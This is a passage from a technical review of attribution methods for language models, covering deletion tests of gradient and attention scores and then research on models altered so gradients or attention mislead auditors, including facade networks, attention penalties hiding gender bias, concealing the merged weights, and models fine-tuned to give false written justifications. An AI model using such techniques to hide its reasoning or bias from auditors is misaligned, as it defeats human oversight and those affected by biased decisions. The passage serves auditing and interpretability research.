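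A single data set can also determine which method has the higher average. On one of the two smaller models, gradient × input had an average controlled comprehensiveness of 0.878 and attention 0.768. That lead came entirely from BoolQ, where scores reached more than 2 because partly blanked text changed the output more than completely blank text did. Without BoolQ, attention averaged 0.567 and gradient × input 0.549. On controlled sufficiency, gradient × input was slightly ahead of attention on both smaller models.

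Huang and Chan's own method, which multiplies gradients by attention-based weights and value vectors, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. But they chose the number of layers it uses for each data set and model using the same scores, so its lead is probably overstated. They also found that on SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. It's unclear whether the model needs that much context to do the task or the methods rank the top tokens incorrectly.

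Pramanik and colleagues compared integrated gradients with attention rollout on three models and three data sets, using the older, uncontrolled measures. Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations of model and data set. This is weak evidence, because the comparison has the flaw that Huang and Chan describe and because several of the reported values are negative, although neither measure can fall below zero as Huang and Chan define it.

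### Reasoning models and learned scores

Two studies from autumn 2026 apply similar tests to changes in a model's internal vectors and to its components. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a hint affects two models that reason in writing, Gemma-4-E4B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. The models judged who was at fault in everyday ethical disputes. One version of each prompt included a hint from the user that the story's author was in the wrong.

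Im and colleagues kept each written response fixed and trained a small network to edit the model's internal vectors halfway through its layers. The edits made the next-word probabilities under one of two prompts resemble those under the other. They then used integrated gradients to score how much the edit at each position contributed to this effect. To check the scores, they removed one edit at a time and ran the rest of the model again.

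For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between the score and the measured effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of the edit alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added information. However, mixing extreme and random cases tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical selection would, and ten edits per response is a small sample.

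This setting was also favourable to integrated gradients. The path starts from zero edits, which is the ordinary model reading an ordinary prompt, and the ablation sets an edit to that same zero. A path that starts from blank embeddings has neither advantage, so we can't infer from these correlations how well the method would rank the words of a prompt.

Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5 per cent of the indentation tokens were among the top 5 per cent of scores. When Im and colleagues replaced the original model's vectors at these tokens and at the question with vectors from the other prompt, a substantial part of the hint's influence moved with them. A test of plausibility would have counted these tokens as errors, because a human annotator would probably not have marked them.

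Arora and colleagues compared gradients with scores learned through training. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, scores components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks. It repeatedly picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the values of the rest with those from a second prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the original answer. This produces a single ranking that should work however many components are kept.

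They tested it on 12 combinations of model and task from a public benchmark, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The learned scores did significantly better than every other method they tried, including gradient × input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP's altered backward pass. On the benchmark's hidden test set, the version that scores connections between components reached 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. AttnLRP ranked components much as the learned scores did. The weaker gradient methods gave similar rankings for attention heads but not for feed-forward blocks, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had also found ordinary gradients unreliable.

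The benchmark behind the score of 5.6 measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to an alternative when it keeps only the top components, and a value of 1 matches the full model. A score of 5.6 means that the reduced models preferred the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, which does not obviously make them more faithful to it. The measure also gives most of its weight to large sets of components. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the value rises from about 0 with half of the components to 1 with all of them, forming a triangle with area ½ × 0.5 × 1.

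Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that rewards small sets that still give the right answer. Integrated gradients came close to the learned scores or beat them on this measure, depending on the kind of component. This was no longer true after the researchers changed the training to favour small sets. They did not test attention weights as scores.

### Why the rankings change

Tasks differ in how their evidence is spread across the text. A film review often repeats its verdict, so a method that finds only one of several redundant words can look poor. In BoolQ, the evidence may be one sentence that matches the question, and the gradient methods found it better than attention did. A news story usually contains many words about its topic, which may be why no method reliably beat random choice on AG News with the chat model.

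The result also depends on which output the test measures. Liu and colleagues record the probability of one correct word. Huang and Chan's deletion test counts changes of label, while their controlled measures compare the whole next-word distribution. If blanking a token moves probability from "film" to "movie", both probability measures register a large change, but a sentiment label stays the same. A method that explains a particular logit has an advantage only if the test depends on that logit.

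A good deletion score shows that the selected tokens, as a group, matter more on average than random ones when they are replaced with one kind of blank. It is weak evidence about how tokens should be ranked within the group. If the top 5 per cent of a 100-token passage is removed and one of those five tokens carries the answer, the other four could be arbitrary and the score would hardly change. A good score also doesn't show that the lowest-ranked tokens are irrelevant, because the test may never remove them without also removing the tokens at the top.

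A method can beat random choice and still fall far short of the best possible ranking. On SST-2, the gradient norm's area was 12.2, about a fifth of the 56.4 that Madsen and colleagues reached by searching for the best order. An average over 1,000 passages also doesn't establish that the map is accurate for any one of them. In Gemma, the median correlation was 0.58, so half of the responses had a correlation at or below that level.

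Anyone who needs to rely on a particular gradient map can test it by replacing the top-scoring tokens in that prompt with zeros and comparing the result with that of zeroing several random sets of the same size. They can then repeat the test with plausible substitute words instead of zeros. A few dozen forward passes are usually enough. If zeroing the top tokens changes the answer but several different substitutes leave it unchanged, the unfamiliar input is a more likely cause than the missing words.

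## Models altered so that gradients or attention mislead

A developer with a stake in how a gradient map looks can change a model's gradients or attention weights and leave its answers almost unchanged. The deletion tests used models whose developers had no such stake.

### A small ripple with a steep slope

Suppose we add 0.001 sin(5000*x*) to a model's output, where *x* is one of the input numbers. A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the output changes by at most 0.001. The slope changes by

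$$\frac{d}{dx}\,0.001\sin(5000x) = 5\cos(5000x)$$

which can be as large as 5. A ripple half as high and ten times as fast would change the output half as much and the slope five times as much.

Suppose a classifier outputs 2*a*, where *a* = 1 stands for "superb" and *b* = 1 for "the". Adding 0.001 sin(5000(*b* − 1)) to the output changes the gradient at this input from (2, 0) to (2, 5). Both the gradient and gradient × input now rank "the" above "superb", even though replacing "the" could change the output by at most 0.001.

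The new gradient is still correct. Raising *b* by 0.0001 raises the output by 0.00048, close to the 0.0005 that the gradient predicts. For a step of 0.01, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.05, but the output falls by 0.0003. The output does depend on "the", but only trivially. A ripple can also hide a word's influence. Subtracting 0.0004 sin(5000(*a* − 1)) cancels the slope at "superb", so the word scores zero.

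Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, assume that real data fill only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. They prove that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on that surface but almost any chosen gradients. Training determines how the output varies along the surface, but not in the many directions that lead off it.

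Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is zero for every real applicant. But the gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. In this example, that leaves about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, which makes the discrimination visible again.

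This repair would be hard to apply to text, because text can't change in small steps. In principle, two models could give the same output for every possible text and still have completely different gradients at those texts.

### A second network that supplies the gradients

In 2020, Wang and colleagues altered a BERT classifier so that its gradients would mislead. They trained a small second network, which they called a facade, to make close to uniform predictions, favouring no answer, and to concentrate its gradient scores on chosen words. They then added its outputs to those of the classifier. BERT still determined nearly all the predictions, but the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the facade's slopes dominated.

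The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99 per cent of film-review sentences. The table shows how often the first word of the sentence had the highest score. The gradient score is the absolute value of gradient × input. The last column is for a version in which Wang and colleagues also trained BERT to keep its own gradients small.

| Score | Original BERT | With the facade | With the facade and BERT's gradients suppressed |
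|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

The attack was weaker on question answering, where the share for the plain gradient rose from 0.5 to 49.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues differentiated the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. Switching from logits to probabilities therefore doesn't undo this manipulation, though it does undo one that adds the same function to every logit.

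*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes SmoothGrad as an approximate remedy for a different attack, in which someone alters the input slightly to change the map. SmoothGrad would also remove the sine ripple, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduces the average slope from 5 to about 0.00002. But averaging over noise hardly weakened the facade's slopes, so they must extend over a wider region than the ripple's.

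Wang and colleagues also tried to hide a bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that the model would rely on gender. In the original model, gender pronouns had gradient scores 15 per cent above those of the average token. After the researchers added a facade that highlighted common words such as "the", the pronouns' scores fell to 56 per cent below the average. The facade came from the film-review task, so a developer could reuse one across models.

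### Why integrated gradients held up

Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance, the axiom that models computing the same function get the same scores. The merged model was apparently close enough to the original for the scores to stay close. But the plain gradient satisfies the same axiom, so the axiom can't be the whole explanation. Resistance also depends on how much each score changes between two functions that are nearly the same.

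A tiny change to a function can change its slope at one point by any amount. But integrated gradients add up slopes along a path, so the rises and falls of a ripple cancel. In the toy classifier with a zero baseline, the exact score is 2 for "superb" and −0.001 for "the". A rough calculation with 20 steps gives "the" a score of 0.26, but a careful user would notice that the scores sum to 2.26 instead of 2.00.

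When Wang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the facade alone, the first word had the highest score in every film-review sentence. In the merged model, these scores were probably too small to outweigh BERT's, because the facade's output hardly varied. Suppressing BERT's gradients made the attack much more effective on film reviews, but on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the first word had the highest score in only 5.6 per cent of cases.

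The bank example shows that integrated gradients can fail completely. For an applicant with an income of 1, taxes stay at 0.4 times income along the whole path from zero. The original and altered classifiers agree at every point on this path, yet the altered one gives income a score of 400.1, taxes −400 and gender at most 0.9. Near-identical outputs along the path limit how much the sum of the scores can change, but not how much individual scores can change.

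### Attention trained away from the words a model uses

To manipulate attention, a developer needs only an extra term in the training objective. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of words that a model should appear to ignore and added the penalty

$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of chosen words, $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If half of the attention goes to these words, the penalty is 0.69λ. If 1 per cent does, it is 0.01λ. For models with several heads, they penalised either the average or the highest attention that any head gave to the words, in case an auditor looked at the heads one by one.

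On a similar task of telling surgeons from physicians, a BiLSTM originally gave gender words 50.3 per cent of its attention. The penalty reduced this to 0.08 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. Without gender words, accuracy was 93.3 per cent, so the model was still using them. The evidence was clearer on a task built so that only pronouns reveal the answer. BERT's average attention to the pronouns fell from 80.8 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent, but its accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent without pronouns. The method worked less well on film reviews with an unrelated sentence attached, where the BiLSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9 to about 61 per cent.

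Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the models kept using the words. The BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. Even after they set the attention on pronouns to zero, the model classified over 99 per cent of the pronoun examples correctly. A simpler model applied attention directly to the embeddings, so it could not pass information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' embeddings much longer, so that a small attention weight multiplied a large vector.

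They also showed three graduate students attention maps for the biographies and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66 per cent of the original maps and for none of the manipulated ones. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated maps at 2.67 out of 4, close to the originals' 3.00. Maps from a rival model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00, because they often put all the attention on one uninformative word. A manipulation is more plausible when it leaves words such as "medicine" highlighted, though three readers are a very small sample.

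### Whether the comparison is fair to attention

In Wang and colleagues' merged model, the gradient still correctly measures how steeply the output responds to tiny changes in the first word. The mistake is to infer that the first word is important. Attention weights have no comparable guaranteed relationship to the output, even in an ordinary model.

An attention weight, like a gradient, has an exact meaning even in a model altered to mislead. It is the share of a value vector in a head's output, and Pruthi and colleagues' training does not change that. The gradient's advantage is that it relates the model's input to its output, whereas an attention weight relates two vectors inside the model. This advantage may help little in looking for bias, because nearly every token has a nonzero gradient.

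Attention also offers better measures than raw weights. Suppose "she" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 3, and all other words have a value of 0, so the output is 1.5. A manipulated model could produce the same output with a weight of 0.005 and a value of 300. The weight falls by 99 per cent, but the length of the weighted vector, which Kobayashi and colleagues recommend measuring, stays at 1.5. The full gradient would also show the word's influence, since the slope for the attention score of "she" is 0.005 × (300 − 1.5), or about 1.5. But if we hold the weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, only the slope of 0.005 for the value remains. Vector lengths would not reveal the BiLSTM's method, which moves the information to other positions. A gradient taken at the embeddings includes the effect of that movement, although Pruthi and colleagues did not test whether it would highlight the pronouns.

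Attention seems easier to manipulate than gradients. When Wang and colleagues tried to train misleading gradients directly into a language classifier, its accuracy fell noticeably in preliminary experiments. They had to merge the classifier with a second network, which made the model as large as the bigger of the two standard BERT models. But nobody has compared the two attacks by using them to hide the same words in the same model.

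### Outside auditors and developers

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and a rejected applicant. In an adversarial setting, whoever supplies the explanation has a reason to choose one that looks harmless. Bastings and Filippova assumed that the user was a model developer when they argued for gradient scores, so their argument applies to cooperative settings but not to an audit.

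More access helps an auditor only if it is the right kind. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analyses which manipulations an auditor could detect. The paper covers manipulated predictions rather than manipulated explanations, in models for tabular data, but its reasoning plausibly applies to a facade too.

| What the auditor receives | Developer edited the parameters | Developer trained many models and picked one |
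|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the ability to query the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor may not be able to detect a facade from the weights alone. Wang and colleagues describe how to hide the join by shuffling the rows and columns of the merged matrices and adding small noise, although they did not study concealment in depth. Fine-tuning the model might remove the facade, but it would also change the model, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a new map revealed the earlier tampering or a real change caused by fine-tuning. The concern in the table's last column also applies to attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention on the Diabetes task varied a great deal between training runs with different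 random starting values, so a developer might get a convenient map for that task just by retraining.

An auditor can avoid these problems by testing behaviour directly, for example by replacing "she" with "he" in many biographies and counting how often the predicted profession changes. A facade that leaves nearly all predictions unchanged can't alter this count much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the ability to query a system should be the minimum for an audit, because the answers show how the system behaves. This assumes the auditor gets the same model as the public. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that a provider can also alter selected outputs to deceive an auditor.

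Swapping words tests only the differences the auditor thinks of, so auditors still have reason to look inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends access to weights, activations, gradients and training records. Methods that don't use gradients, such as LIME, are unaffected by a facade, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can fool LIME too. Wang and colleagues don't know whether one model could fool every method at once, and recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible.

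Developers who study their own models don't face deliberate deception, but they still can't assume that training has kept the gradients informative, because training fits the outputs on real text and leaves the slopes between words largely unconstrained. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* tested seven attribution methods on language models by hiding relevant text among irrelevant text, and found that all of them gave noticeable scores to the irrelevant text. For developers, this is ordinary measurement error, which deletion tests can help estimate.

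### Current models

Recent attacks on attribution maps have mostly involved images. *eXIAA* (2025) alters images to change the maps of two classifiers, one of them a Transformer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while preserving its predictions. It describes the security of explanations for such models as largely unexplored. Nobody appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on a large model that generates text.

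Their construction doesn't depend on BERT's size, and it also worked on an LSTM, but a merged model must match the original more closely to generate text than to classify it. If the merged model chose the same next token 99 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were independent, it would write the same 100-token answer as the original only about 37 per cent of the time. That may not deter a developer, because an outsider without the original model couldn't compare the answers.

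Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied models that mislead through their written explanations instead. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules about ten labelled fields, such as the price and colour of a car. They trained a third of the copies to justify their answers with a false rule that used different fields. A second language model then guessed the real rule from ten of each copy's answers and used that guess to predict further answers.

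For the copies with false justifications, the second model's predictions were 75.0 per cent accurate when it was given only the ten answers and 73.1 per cent when it was also given the justifications. Adding gradient norms raised accuracy to 77.6 per cent, and adding RelP scores, which use an altered backward pass, raised it to 78.7. These gains are modest, and the models were small and followed artificial rules. Gradients helped more in identifying which fields the rule used: a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields rose from 64.2 to 73.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues did not alter the models' gradients, so they did not test whether gradients would still help if a developer had added a facade because they expected an auditor to use them.
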